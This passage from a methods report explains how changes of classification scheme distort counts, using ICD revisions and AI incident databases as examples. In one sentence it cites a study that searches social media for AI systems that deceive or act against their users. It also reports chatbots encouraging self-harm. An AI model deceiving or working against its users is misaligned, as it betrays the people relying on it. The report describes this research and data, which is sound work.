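The convoluted pattern often arises when two classifications divide a subject by different principles. ICD-9-CM sorted spotting (light bleeding) in pregnancy by whether the woman gave birth during that episode of care, and ICD-10-CM sorts it by trimester. A visit before delivery could fall in any trimester, and a visit in the third trimester may or may not have included the birth, so translation loses information in both directions. A crosswalk between IBM's atlas and MIT's domain taxonomy would probably have many convoluted links too, because the atlas sorts risks by origin and the taxonomy sorts them by effect.

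The 36% is a share of all the codes in the mapping, and it varies by specialty, from 5% in haematology to 60% in obstetrics and injuries. Boyd and colleagues also examined Illinois bills from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, for 24,008 emergency department visits. Convoluted diagnoses accounted for 27% of the costs. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) mistakenly attributes the 36% to the Medicaid bills, so it presents a figure about codes as one about patients.

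### Why 43% of codes can be 14% of payments

Caskey and colleagues applied the same five patterns to the codes that Illinois internal medicine doctors billed to Medicaid in 2010. Of these codes, 25% were convoluted, and they accounted for 22% of visits and 30% of payments. In rheumatology, convoluted codes accounted for more than half of visits.

A tangled set of links may still preserve the medical meaning, so four physicians reviewed 295 of the codes. They chose all 235 convoluted codes that doctors had used at least ten times, plus 60 of the most frequently used codes with simpler patterns. They found three kinds of problem:

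- **Information loss.** "Angina decubitus", chest pain that comes on when the patient lies down, became "Other forms of angina pectoris".
- **Overlapping categories.** "Other and unspecified hyperlipidemia" split into an "other" code and an "unspecified" code, with no clear difference for a practising doctor.
- **Inconsistency.** Pain in multiple joints became pain in an unspecified joint.

The physicians assigned 129 codes to one of these groups. The paper reports that these made up 43% of the codes and 14% of the reimbursements, but the two percentages have different denominators.

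| The 129 problem codes as a share of | Share |
|---|---|
| The 295 codes that the physicians reviewed | 43% |
| All 3,191 codes in the data | 4% |
| Payments for the reviewed codes | 33% |
| All payments | 14.5% |

The 4% and 14.5% are minimums because nobody reviewed the other codes. The 43% can't be generalized to internal medicine as a whole, because the physicians deliberately chose codes that were difficult or common. The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 14.5% as a share of codes in one place.

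The results also show that a convoluted pattern may indicate lost meaning but doesn't prove it. The physicians judged 166 of the 295 codes consistent. Only 60 of the 295 had simple patterns, so at least 106 of the 235 convoluted codes kept their clinical meaning. *The complexity and challenges of the international classification of diseases, ninth revision* (2015), a study of emergency medicine, found a similar result. It classed 27% of 1,830 codes as convoluted but found only 23% of the convoluted transitions clinically incorrect, and these incorrect transitions affected 8% of visits.

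Such judgments are also somewhat subjective. The internal medicine physicians' initial agreement was only 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.89 after discussion.

### Links from ICD-10-CM to ICD-11

The World Health Organization now recommends only ICD-11. In *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification*, Nikiema, Thiam and colleagues (2024) built a table of links for the diagnosis codes in a large database from a Boston hospital.

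| Counterparts in ICD-11 | ICD-10-CM codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 24,792 | 85% |
| Several | 3,453 | 12% |
| None | 927 | 3% |

The 85% can hide lost detail because it counts links from the ICD-10-CM side only. For whooping cough caused by an unspecified species of bacterium, ICD-10-CM has one code for cases with pneumonia and another for cases without it. In the researchers' table, both map to "Whooping cough, unspecified" in ICD-11, so each counts as having one counterpart even though the translation drops the pneumonia. The figure for unmatched codes also depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched, because they searched by hand only for codes that appeared in more than 500 hospital stays.

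They also measured the effect on real records, using the Charlson index, which helps predict whether a patient will die within a year from 17 serious conditions. For the stays originally coded in ICD-10-CM, the average score rose from 1.78 to 1.92 after translation, and the correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.74. Some of the change probably comes from their method, which gave each ICD-11 code the conditions of the ICD-10-CM codes translated to it. Still, a table with 85% single links changed many patients' scores, while the average moved fairly little.

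A few unmatched codes can also affect many records, because one hospital stay usually has several diagnoses. Only 337,167 of the 431,231 stays met the study's conditions, which included having a translation for every diagnosis. Other conditions may explain part of the gap.

The quality of a crosswalk's links has to be measured separately from its coverage, the share of codes that have a link. In *Lost in transformation*, three kidney specialists rated links from ICD codes to four other vocabularies. They rated as poor 39% of the links to Phecodes, which group diagnoses for genetic research, and none of the links to the other three. But Phecodes had high coverage, and the ratings included only codes that had a link. A crosswalk that leaves out every doubtful match can easily get good ratings.

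A crosswalk is useful only if the records contain the codes it lists. Chen and colleagues tested their measures on 377,589 records and found that about 60% of the ICD-10 codes in them didn't match the standard list. AI incident databases could have a similar problem if their editors add local categories or change the official names.

### A round-trip test

A simple way to measure loss is to translate categories into another taxonomy and back, then compare the result with the original. Fortin, Reps and Ryan (2022), in *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index*, took the lists of ICD codes that define the index's 17 conditions, translated them into SNOMED CT and back, and had clinical experts review the mismatches. The ICD-based and SNOMED-based definitions disagreed on 700 of 5,348 codes (13.1%). Of these disagreements, 560 arose because several ICD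 codes shared one SNOMED CT code.

The average index barely changed, but the measured prevalence of some conditions changed more. Among Medicaid patients in hospital in 2013, the share with dementia was 8.0% under the original definition and 11.0% under the SNOMED CT version. The researchers considered 213 of the extra codes clinically relevant, which suggests that some mismatches reflected gaps in the original lists rather than errors.

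Anyone can run a similar test on an AI crosswalk with a spreadsheet:

1. List every source category and the number of incidents in it, including categories with no link.
2. Enter the target of each category.
3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the forward links to translate each target back, with all the source categories to choose from.
4. Note whether each category returns alone, returns alongside others, returns as a different category, or doesn't return.
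5. Add up the incidents in each group.

The third step matters because reversing the forward table would reveal mergers but not links that make sense in only one direction. The separate backward file in the GEMs serves the same purpose.

The example below maps six MIT subdomains to NIST's generative AI risks and back. The categories are real, but the links are illustrative, based on a plain reading of the definitions, and the incident counts are invented.

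| MIT subdomain | Incidents | NIST risk | Result of the return trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 40 | Harmful Bias and Homogenization | Two candidates |
| Unequal performance across groups | 10 | Harmful Bias and Homogenization | Two candidates |
| False or misleading information | 60 | Confabulation | Returns alone |
| Compromise of privacy | 50 | Data Privacy | Returns alone |
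| Overreliance and unsafe use | 20 | Human-AI Configuration | Returns alone |
| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 20 | None | Doesn't return |

Half of the categories map back only to themselves, and they contain 130 of the 200 incidents (65%). Another 50 incidents (25%) map back to two possible categories, and the remaining 20 (10%) are lost. Reporting only that five out of six categories have a counterpart would be accurate but would hide the merger.

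The two merged subdomains contain 40 and 10 incidents, so the entropy is 0.72 bits for each of those 50 incidents. Averaged over the 180 incidents that have a link, the loss is 0.20 bits. The 20 unmatched incidents need a separate line in the report, since counting them as zero loss would make the crosswalk look better. If the analyst mapped everything under "Harmful Bias and Homogenization" back to the larger subdomain, 40 incidents would be classified correctly and 10 incorrectly, and the data would show no incidents of unequal performance.

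A category can map to another taxonomy and back to only itself even when the two taxonomies' categories don't match exactly. MIT's "False or misleading information" could include some incidents that don't fit NIST's definition of confabulation, and mapping them to NIST and back would return them to their original category without revealing the mismatch. The relation type should record the mismatch, and a "close" or "narrow" match in the forward direction is a reason to examine the category further.

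The test can also miss an error that occurs in both directions. Suppose the forward table linked "False or misleading information" to "Human-AI Configuration" and "Overreliance and unsafe use" to "Confabulation", and the person translating back made the same mistake. Both subdomains would come back unchanged, but all 80 of their incidents would have the wrong NIST label. To catch this, someone has to read a sample of the incidents and classify them under NIST's list without looking at the crosswalk.

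## What changes of medical coding did to trends

When the United States replaced ICD-9 with ICD-10 for causes of death in 1999, health statisticians took death certificates from 1996 that already had ICD-9 codes and classified them again under ICD-10. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) report the results in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*. The sample contained 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of all deaths of US residents in 1996. Because both sets of figures cover the same deaths, any difference between them comes from the classification or from how coders and software applied it.

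### The comparability ratio

For each cause of death, the statisticians divided the number of deaths under the new scheme by the number under the old one:

comparability ratio = deaths under ICD-10 ÷ deaths under ICD-9

Septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, accounted for 17,791 of the deaths under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10. The ratio of the second count to the first is 1.1949, so the new scheme alone raised the figure by nearly 20%. The count for viral hepatitis fell by about 17%, from 1,346 deaths to 1,123, a ratio of 0.8343.

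| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | ICD-10 includes diagnoses such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia", which ICD-9 put under presenile dementia |
| Nephritis and related kidney diseases | 1.2320 | End-stage renal disease moved into the category |
| Septicemia | 1.1949 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia, and septic shock moved into the category |
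| Cancer | 1.0068 | Deaths moved in and out in similar numbers |
| Viral hepatitis | 0.8343 | Coders now choose HIV when a certificate lists both |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders now choose many other conditions over pneumonia |

These figures were preliminary. Software did most of the recoding and rejected about 20% of the year's records, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of those by hand. The study therefore gives no ratio for some causes that the software routinely rejected, such as maternal deaths and complications of surgery. Part of the fall in viral hepatitis came from a mistake in the software's decision tables. The largest changes remained in the final ratios, which CDC's *Comparability ratio* page lists as 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia.

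The new scheme also changed the ranking of the leading causes of death. The first five kept their places, but the next five didn't.

| Rank in 1996 | Under ICD-9 | Under ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Pneumonia and influenza | Diabetes |
| 7 | Diabetes | Influenza and pneumonia |
| 8 | HIV | Alzheimer's disease |
| 9 | Suicide | HIV |
| 10 | Chronic liver disease | Suicide |

Chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten because Alzheimer's disease, which had not been in the top ten, overtook it. This happened even though chronic liver disease's own ratio was 1.0367, meaning that it had slightly more deaths under ICD-10 than before. The change may even have affected which cause of death ranked first in Puerto Rico, where cancer overtook heart disease in 2002. Kusnoor and colleagues cite a study that attributes this to the move to ICD-10.

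### Why pneumonia deaths fell by 30%

A doctor can list several conditions on a death certificate, but the main statistics count only one, the underlying cause. This is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. Doctors often fill in the form incorrectly, so the World Health Organization has rules for choosing the underlying cause from what they wrote.

Under one of these rules, if the condition a coder would otherwise choose is obviously a direct consequence of another condition on the certificate, the coder must choose that other condition instead. ICD-9 and ICD-10 both have the rule, but ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of a much wider range of conditions. If a certificate gives pneumonia as the cause of death and mentions a stroke as a contributing condition, a coder using ICD-9 might well have recorded pneumonia, but one using ICD-10 would record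 the stroke. The ratio for strokes and related diseases was 1.0588, and most of the added deaths had been pneumonia deaths under ICD-9.

A crosswalk would not have revealed this. Pneumonia has codes 480 to 486 in ICD-9 and J12 to J18 in ICD-10, and the statisticians' table of comparable codes lists the two ranges side by side. A mapper who compared the definitions would probably call them an exact match, and they do describe the same disease. But the ratio for pneumonia alone was 0.6957, so an analyst who used an ICD-9 count as the ICD-10 count without adjusting it would overstate the ICD-10 count by about 44%.

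The uncorrected official totals are misleading. They show deaths from influenza and pneumonia falling by 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. If ICD-10 had already been in use in 1998, the expected total for that year would have been 64,144 (91,871 × 0.6982), and the drop would have been only 0.7%.

Maternal deaths are a similar case. They rose by 13% between 1998 and 1999, but Kusnoor and colleagues report that the rise was not statistically significant once researchers applied the comparability ratio. CDC's final ratio for pregnancy and childbirth is 1.1404, so the new scheme alone should raise the count by about 14%.

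Selection rules can also differ between two similar diseases within one scheme. *COVID-19 as cause of death*, a dual-coding study from the Netherlands, quotes the World Health Organization's special instruction that coders may not attribute a COVID-19 death to another disease, such as cancer. If a certificate lists cancer and pneumonia, an ICD-10 coder will usually choose the cancer, but if it lists cancer and COVID-19 as causes, the coder has to choose COVID-19. The instruction was meant to find every COVID-19 death, which was reasonable in a pandemic, but as a result the totals for pneumonia and COVID-19 don't measure the burden of disease in the same way.

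### What a single ratio leaves out

A ratio of 1 shows only that a category's total stayed the same. Suppose a category has 1,000 deaths under the old scheme, and the new one moves 300 of them out and 300 others in. The ratio is 1, but 30% of the deaths in the category are now different ones. Anyone studying the average age or location of deaths in the category could find a change that has nothing to do with the disease.

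Cancer deaths changed in a similar way, though on a smaller scale. ICD-10 reclassified many deaths from pneumonia to cancer. It also moved others from cancer to HIV, because it allows any cancer to be a consequence of HIV infection, while ICD-9 allowed only a few. To see such movements, analysts need the full table of how many records went from each old category to each new one. Dual coding already produces that table, so publishing only the ratios wastes much of the work.

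Ratios for broad categories can hide large changes in narrower ones. Chronic lower respiratory diseases as a group had a ratio of 1.0478, but the ratio for chronic and unspecified bronchitis was 0.3935, a fall of about 60%. Most of those deaths moved to another category in the same group. Broad categories are usually steadier for this reason, although even very broad ones can shift. *Transitioning health data systems from International Classification of Diseases 10 to Classification 11 in Lebanon* (Harb, Sinno and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of noncommunicable to communicable disease of 3.4 under ICD-10 and 2.3 under ICD-11.

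A ratio can also go out of date. Nearly all the deaths that ICD-10 added to Alzheimer's disease came from presenile dementia, so the ratio changes when the relative number of deaths in the two old categories changes.

| Year | Alzheimer's disease (ICD-9) | Presenile dementia (ICD-9) | Both together ÷ Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 21,397 | 11,877 | 1.56 |
| 1998 | 22,725 | 15,672 | 1.69 |

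Doctors were reporting Alzheimer's-type dementia more often, and ICD-9 counted those deaths as presenile dementia. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the comparability ratio could have reached 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999, the year analysts needed it for. Using the 1996 ratio would have made part of the coding effect look like a real increase in the disease.

The mix of cases can differ between groups of people as well as between years, so CDC warns that a national ratio may not suit figures for one age group, race or sex. Ratios also depend on how a country applies the ICD. The first ratio for motor vehicle accidents was 0.8527, because ICD-10 requires the death certificate to state that the vehicle had a motor. American officials then decided to count any vehicle accident on a road or highway as a motor vehicle accident, and the ratio rose to 0.9754 even though the ICD had not changed.

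According to *Cause-of-death data series to monitor cause-specific mortality across time and space*, only the United States, the United Kingdom and France have run dual-coding studies between successive ICD schemes, and outside the United States the samples were too small for anything but broad categories. American officials intend to run another comparability study, which Anderson (2023) lists in *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US* among the tasks for moving to ICD-11.

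### Telling a jump from a change of slope

American hospitals changed from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in October 2015. Researchers studying the effects mostly had monthly figures under the old scheme up to the change and under the new one afterward. Many used segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the months before the change and another to the months after.

Suppose the number of hospital stays for some injury rises by one a month and reaches 124 in the last month under the old codes. If the trend continues, the first month under the new codes should have 125. If that month has 145 instead, and the number keeps rising by one a month, the series has jumped by 20 and its slope is the same. If that month has 125 but the number then rises by three a month, there is no jump, and the slope has increased by two.

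The model is Y = b₀ + b₁t + b₂D + b₃s, where Y is the monthly figure and t counts the months from the start of the series. D is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and s counts the months since the change, starting from 0. The coefficient b₂ is the size of the jump, and b₃ is the change in slope. Researchers also have to allow for seasons and for correlation between neighbouring months, or the usual significance tests are unreliable.

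It is reasonable to attribute jumps to the new codes and gradual changes to real trends, but either attribution can be wrong. A new law that comes into force in the same month might cause a real jump, and coders who take a year to learn a scheme could cause a gradual change in the counts.

### Injuries in Kentucky and twelve states

*Interrupted time series design* (Slavova, Costich and colleagues, 2018) applied that method to hospital stays for injury in Kentucky from January 2012 to December 2017. In October 2015, the share of injuries coded as unintentional jumped by 3.34 percentage points, and the share coded as undetermined intent fell by 3.39 points. The two changes nearly cancel, which suggests that cases moved from undetermined to unintentional.

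The probable cause was another coding rule. ICD-10-CM requires coders to record an injury as accidental if the medical notes don't give the intent, and allows "undetermined" only if the notes state that nobody could determine the intent. As with pneumonia, a rule outside the categories changed the counts while the category names stayed the same.

Hospital stays for poisoning also jumped, by 1.29 per 100,000 people. ICD-9-CM identified poisoning through a separate code for the cause of an injury, which hospitals could omit and still be paid. ICD-10-CM includes it in the diagnosis code, which is required for payment, so hospitals probably began recording cases they had previously missed.

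The share of assaults did not jump in October 2015, but it rose steadily afterwards, which it had not done before. Slavova and colleagues tested different dates for the break and found that March 2015, seven months before the new codes, best fitted the number of assaults. Death certificates supported a real increase, since Kentucky's homicide rate rose from 4.6 per 100,000 in 2014 to 6.9 in 2016. An analyst who attributed every change near October 2015 to the new codes would have dismissed a real rise in violence.

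In Kentucky, the share of injury records with a code for the cause fell from 91.7% in September to 83.7% in October, then returned to 91.6% in November. With October included, the model estimated a drop of about 1.5 points in the level of the series. Without October there was no significant drop, so the apparent change in level came from a problem that lasted one month. This is a good reason to look at the graph as well as the coefficients.

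*Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* (Sebastião, Metzger and colleagues, 2021) covers 274,439 hospital stays from 2011 to 2017 among patients aged 19 to 44 in 12 states. Most effects on particular causes of injury were small or negligible. But stays involving traumatic brain injury jumped at the transition by 0.60 per 100,000 people, about a sixth of the level the study's trend line gives for the month before.

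The share of injuries coded as unintentional rose by 1.1 percentage points, as the Kentucky results would suggest. But the main offsetting fall here was in assaults, at 1.0 point, while undetermined intent fell by only 0.15 points. The same change of coding scheme had a different effect in this study, which excluded poisonings and covered only young adults.

Sebastião and colleagues estimated injury severity by translating ICD-10-CM codes back into ICD-9-CM with the General Equivalence Mappings, which gave some codes several possible translations of different severity. The share of severe injuries jumped by 6.7 percentage points when they always chose the most severe translation, but didn't change significantly when they chose the least severe. Both results come from the same hospital stays, so a reader who saw only the first would think that severe injuries had suddenly become much more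 common. For studies of severely injured patients, they recommend choosing the least severe translation.

### Psychosis and the search box

*Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compares monthly diagnosis rates in ten American health systems for a year before and a year after the change. The systems had between eight and nine million members. Rates in seven of the eight categories, including depression and schizophrenia, stayed level or changed gradually. The rate for the eighth, psychosis other than schizophrenia, fell 31%, from 48 to 33 per 100,000 members, although the paper's text describes the drop as almost 40%.

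The codes themselves don't seem to explain this, because the old code for unspecified psychosis has an obvious counterpart in ICD-10-CM. Stewart and colleagues looked instead at the software doctors use to record diagnoses, which suggests a code when a doctor types a phrase. In one health system, 31 phrases led to the old code, including 11 that contained "confusion" and five that contained "dementia". Only 16 of the 31 led to the new code for unspecified psychosis. Phrases about confusion or dementia now led to other codes, such as disorientation, or to none.

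Two other findings fit this explanation. The fall was largest among people aged 65 or over, who are more likely to have confusion with other medical causes. In a second health system, where the fall was smaller, 13 of the 14 phrases for the old code already contained the word "psychosis". The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers examined only these two systems in such detail and didn't check patients' notes. If it is right, the fall came from correcting an old error, and the new figures are probably more accurate.

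### Opioid overdoses and the analyst's own definition

Yang, Pasalic and colleagues (2021) studied drug overdoses in six states in *Interrupted time series analysis to evaluate the performance of drug overdose morbidity indicators*. They used monthly data on emergency visits and hospital stays, starting in January 2010 and ending between 2016 and 2018, depending on the state. A hospital record has one field for the main diagnosis and many more for other diagnoses, so they tested three ways of finding overdoses in the old records. The narrowest used only the main diagnosis and the first valid code for the cause of injury, and the broadest used every field. For the new records, they searched every field.

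| State | Jump in opioid overdose stays, narrowest old definition | Jump, broadest old definition |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 1.56 | 0.63 |
| Missouri | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| Montana | 0.74 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Nevada | 1.17 | 0.55 |
| New Mexico | 1.44 | 0.76 |
| Tennessee | 1.34 | 0.64 |

The figures are monthly stays per 100,000 people. Searching every field in both periods cut the jump roughly in half, so much of it came from comparing a narrow search before October 2015 with a broad one afterwards. For emergency visits, the jump disappeared in New Mexico and was no longer significant in Nevada. Some of the remaining jump may have been a real increase, because fentanyl was spreading during these years and the model had no separate term for it.

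A mismatched definition can reverse the direction of a change. Two earlier studies found that hospital stays for opioid overdose fell by 10.2% and 12.4% when the codes changed. Yang and colleagues point out that both studies counted assaults and self-harm under the old codes but not under the new ones, which could account for the fall.

They advise analysts to mark the change with a labelled vertical line on any graph and to include a term for it in statistical models. They also advise against reporting a single figure for 2015 that combines both sets of codes. One alternative is to report only the first nine months.

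### Conditions that barely moved

Counts in most categories stayed fairly stable through both changes. CDC's table has 26 final ratios for causes of death, some of them for overlapping categories, and 19 are within 5% of 1. The ratio is 1.0022 for suicide, 1.0020 for homicide and 1.0073 for breast cancer. People seldom disagree about whether a death belongs in these categories, and applying the selection rules rarely replaces them with another cause.

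Hospital data show a similar pattern. Kusnoor and colleagues describe a study of a million patients in the veterans' health system, in which 34 chronic conditions were recorded largely consistently before and after the change. The exceptions included Alzheimer's disease and spinal cord injury, which became more common in the records, and HIV and arthritis, which became less common. A study of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, found sudden changes ranging from −8.9% for irregular heartbeat to +10.9% for psychoses.

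That rise in psychoses contrasts with the fall in the ten health systems. The two studies covered different patients and may have defined the category differently, but the contrast is a reason not to borrow an adjustment from someone else's data. Kusnoor and colleagues also note that researchers generally haven't established whether a given break in a trend came from the mapping, coding errors or the codes themselves.

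A typical category therefore needs little or no correction, but a few need a lot. The complexity of the links does not reliably predict which ones, since pneumonia and unspecified psychosis both needed large corrections despite having simple counterparts. Checking the selection rules, the default codes and the software would have found more of these categories.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

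Medicine replaced one official scheme with another on a fixed date, whereas AI taxonomies coexist, sometimes within a single database. Segmented regression would suit an AI database that changed its taxonomy on a known day. It can't help someone compare two databases that have always used different taxonomies, because neither series contains a change of taxonomy.

The records are also collected differently. Almost every death in the United States produces a certificate, and trained coders complete the hospital forms, which hospitals need in order to be paid. AI incident databases depend heavily on news reports, so a sudden rise in one category could come from a new coding rule, more harm or more interest from journalists. Dual coding avoids part of this problem because it codes the same records twice, but the resulting ratio could still go out of date, as the one for Alzheimer's disease did.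 For example, a ratio measured when most "misinformation" incidents were chatbot errors may no longer apply once most are deepfakes.

The sizes of the medical breaks therefore don't carry over to AI taxonomies. The 0.70 for pneumonia is not an estimate for hallucinations, nor is it a worst case. AI taxonomies often differ from each other much more than two revisions of the ICD do, which should make the breaks larger, but they also have far fewer categories, which may make the breaks smaller.

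The causes of the breaks are more likely to carry over to AI incident databases. A database that allows one main label per incident needs a rule for choosing it, as a death certificate does. If the editors switched from labelling the first thing that went wrong to labelling the most serious harm, the Air Canada case could move from false information to financial loss, even if the category names and definitions stayed the same. An instruction to label unknown intent as "unintentional" instead of "other" would probably affect counts in MIT's causal taxonomy the way the ICD-10-CM guideline affected injury counts in Kentucky. Where a language model assigns the labels, a new model or a reworded prompt could shift the counts, as the search phrases did for psychosis.

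AI researchers can check a suspected break in a trend by classifying the same incidents under both schemes. This is easier for them than it was for hospital statisticians in 2015, because the public AI incident databases hold thousands of incidents rather than millions of records and usually keep the original reports or links to them.

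## Converting AI incident counts, at one date and over time

A record in an AI incident database may cover one suicide, a scam with hundreds of victims, or a general problem that a journalist wrote about. A crosswalk changes only a record's category, so an analyst has to find out what the records cover before converting any totals. The statisticians who recoded death certificates didn't have this problem, because each certificate covers one death.

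### What one record stands for

The AIID's editors group reports into incident records by hand. They sometimes put several related events in one record when the press treats them as a single unfolding story. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, some records describe hundreds of instances of a harm and others only one.

The OECD's monitor, AIM, uses software to group reports. A news service, Event Registry, gathers articles about the same event into a cluster, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The monitor adds further articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the software will probably treat anything published later as a separate event. Another step compares each new event with the ten most similar ones in the monitor and merges any that a language model classifies as the same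 event, which should catch some late articles. But the *pragmatic classification framework* found many more duplicates in AIM than in the AIID.

Four days is short, because reports of an incident can appear much later. Air Canada's chatbot gave its wrong answer in November 2022, but the case became widely known through a tribunal ruling in February 2024. Other researchers allow more time. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches social media for posts about AI systems that deceive or act against their users, merges similar posts about the same product and action if they appear within 60 days. The paper acknowledges that missed duplicates raise its total and wrong merges lower it. Allmendinger and colleagues count a harmful episode and any later lawsuits or investigations as one incident.

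*The Agent Incident Registry* started with 602 candidate reports and merged them into 487 records. A malware campaign gets one record no matter how many people it affects, so a category with ten records may have more victims than one with a hundred.

A case study in the *pragmatic classification framework* shows how much a count can depend on whether the unit is a record or a harm. The study looked at how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users sought support. There were 12 matching AIID records for 2025, and a language model estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six records described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were general accounts of the problem. Nearly all of the estimated harms came from two of the general accounts, one of which concerned a statement by OpenAI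 about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms estimated from those records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching AIM records | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates or general accounts | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations, estimated from usage figures | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

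Every row shows an increase, but its size depends almost entirely on the unit. The estimated number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The conversation estimate rests on a large assumption, that OpenAI's percentages apply to all chatbots. The incident records alone couldn't have shown the fall, because they don't include conversations that went well.

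The case study also shows why an analyst shouldn't estimate a conversion rate by dividing one database's total by another's. AIM had 77 matching records for 2025 and the AIID had 12, but most of the difference came from duplicates and general accounts. None of it came from differences in categories, because the researchers applied the same question to both databases.

Counting incidents by the date of their records can also mislead. Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup* lists 109 new AIID incidents for February to April 2026, and Atherton's next roundup lists 148 for May to July. Some of these records describe older events, so the 36% rise is poor evidence that AI did more harm in the later months. It is better to count by the date of the harm where possible. Allmendinger and colleagues had a start date for 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents and used the database's date for the other 865. They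 checked that their results held under either date.

### Four ways to convert the same counts

Suppose source category A1 holds 100 incidents and is linked to target categories B1, B2 and B3. A2 holds 50 incidents and is linked only to B1. Each incident has one label, and every incident fits somewhere in the target taxonomy.

| Method | B1 | B2 | B3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the count along every link | 150 | 100 | 100 | 350 |
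| Split A1 equally | 83 | 33 | 33 | 150 before rounding |
| Give the possible range | 50 to 150 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 150 |
| Split A1 by the results of dual coding | 120 | 20 | 10 | 150 |

Copying turns 150 incidents into 350 because it counts each incident in A1 three times. Anyone who compares the totals will notice the error, but it wouldn't be visible in a chart of B1 alone.

Errors from equal splitting are harder to catch because the total is right. The method assumes that A1's incidents divide evenly among the three targets, but the only evidence for this is that the mapping links A1 to three categories. If the mapper later divided B3 into two categories, B1's figure would fall from 83 to 75 even though nobody had learned anything new about the incidents.

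The range needs no such assumption. B1 must contain the 50 incidents from A2 and could contain any number of the 100 from A1, so it holds between 50 and 150. This range is wide, but it is enough for an analyst who only needs to know whether B1 has more than 40 incidents. Reading some of the records narrows it. If the analyst reads 40 of A1's incidents and finds that 30 belong in B1 and 10 do not, then B1 holds between 80 and 140.

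*The Agent Incident Registry* publishes a similar range for a different question. Its curators recorded whether an AI agent itself acted in each event, and marked 113 records where this was debatable. Under their labels, 33% of the events in which an agent acted caused real harm. Relabeling the debatable records could move this share as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

Dual coding gives the best estimate. Suppose coders classify a sample of A1's 100 incidents under both taxonomies and find that 70% belong in B1, 20% in a second category and 10% in a third. B1 then gets an estimated 70 incidents from A1 and 50 from A2, for a total of 120. Splitting A1's incidents equally among the three categories would have put B1's total at about 83, nearly a third lower.

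The sample share also has a margin of error, which at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) for a share p in a random sample of n incidents. With p = 0.7 and n = 200, the margin is 0.064, so the true share going to B1 is probably between 64% and 76%. A1 has only 100 incidents in this example, so a sample of 200 would have to come from elsewhere, such as earlier years of the same database.

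That margin applies to the long-run share. Chance also affects how these 100 incidents divide, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 50 heads. If we allow for both kinds of error, B1 probably holds between 109 and 131 incidents. If the records are available, the analyst can avoid both by reading all 100.

Estimates for small categories are less certain relative to their size. The margin for B3's 10% is about 4 points, so its true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 14%. A claim that B3 had doubled since last year would need a sample much larger than 200.

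### When an incident has several labels

Many databases allow several labels per incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* assigns 964 OWASP codes to 451 records, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 of the records have more than one code. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), which classifies the actions that organisations took after AI incidents, applies 23,994 labels to 6,893 entries, an average of about 3.5 each.

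Suppose coders in the earlier example can give each incident any number of labels. Of A1's 100 incidents, they put 60 in B1 only, 20 in both B1 and B2, 10 in B2 only and 10 in B3 only. They put all 50 of A2's incidents in B1 only. An analyst could then count these incidents in at least three ways.

| Counting rule | B1 | B2 | B3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label | 130 | 30 | 10 | 170 |
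| Count only the main label, here B1 for the 20 shared incidents | 130 | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| Divide each incident equally among its labels | 120 | 20 | 10 | 150 |

Counting every label gives the correct number of incidents that involved B2, but the total of 170 is a count of labels, not incidents. Counting only the main label keeps the total at 150 but omits two-thirds of the incidents that involved B2. Dividing each incident among its labels also preserves the total, but half an incident is hard to explain to someone affected by it.

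To merge the counts of categories that share incidents, an analyst needs the incident records, or at least a count of how many incidents have each combination of labels. If a later edition combined B1 and B2, adding their counts would give 160, but only 140 different incidents have either label.

The range also changes when coders can give an incident several labels, because A1's incidents could all belong in B1, B2 and B3 at once. The largest possible number of labels is then 350, the total from copying, and the smallest is 150. An analyst who copies counts into such a taxonomy should therefore present each count as a maximum.

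The MIT AI Incident Tracker requires one category per taxonomy for each incident, so its counts can't be compared directly with those from a database that allows several. If an incident involved both fraud and a breach of privacy, the tracker would count it once and the other database twice, even if their definitions were identical. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests that a future version could score how relevant every category is to an incident. That would keep more information, but users would still need a rule for turning the scores into counts.

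### Which incidents have labels

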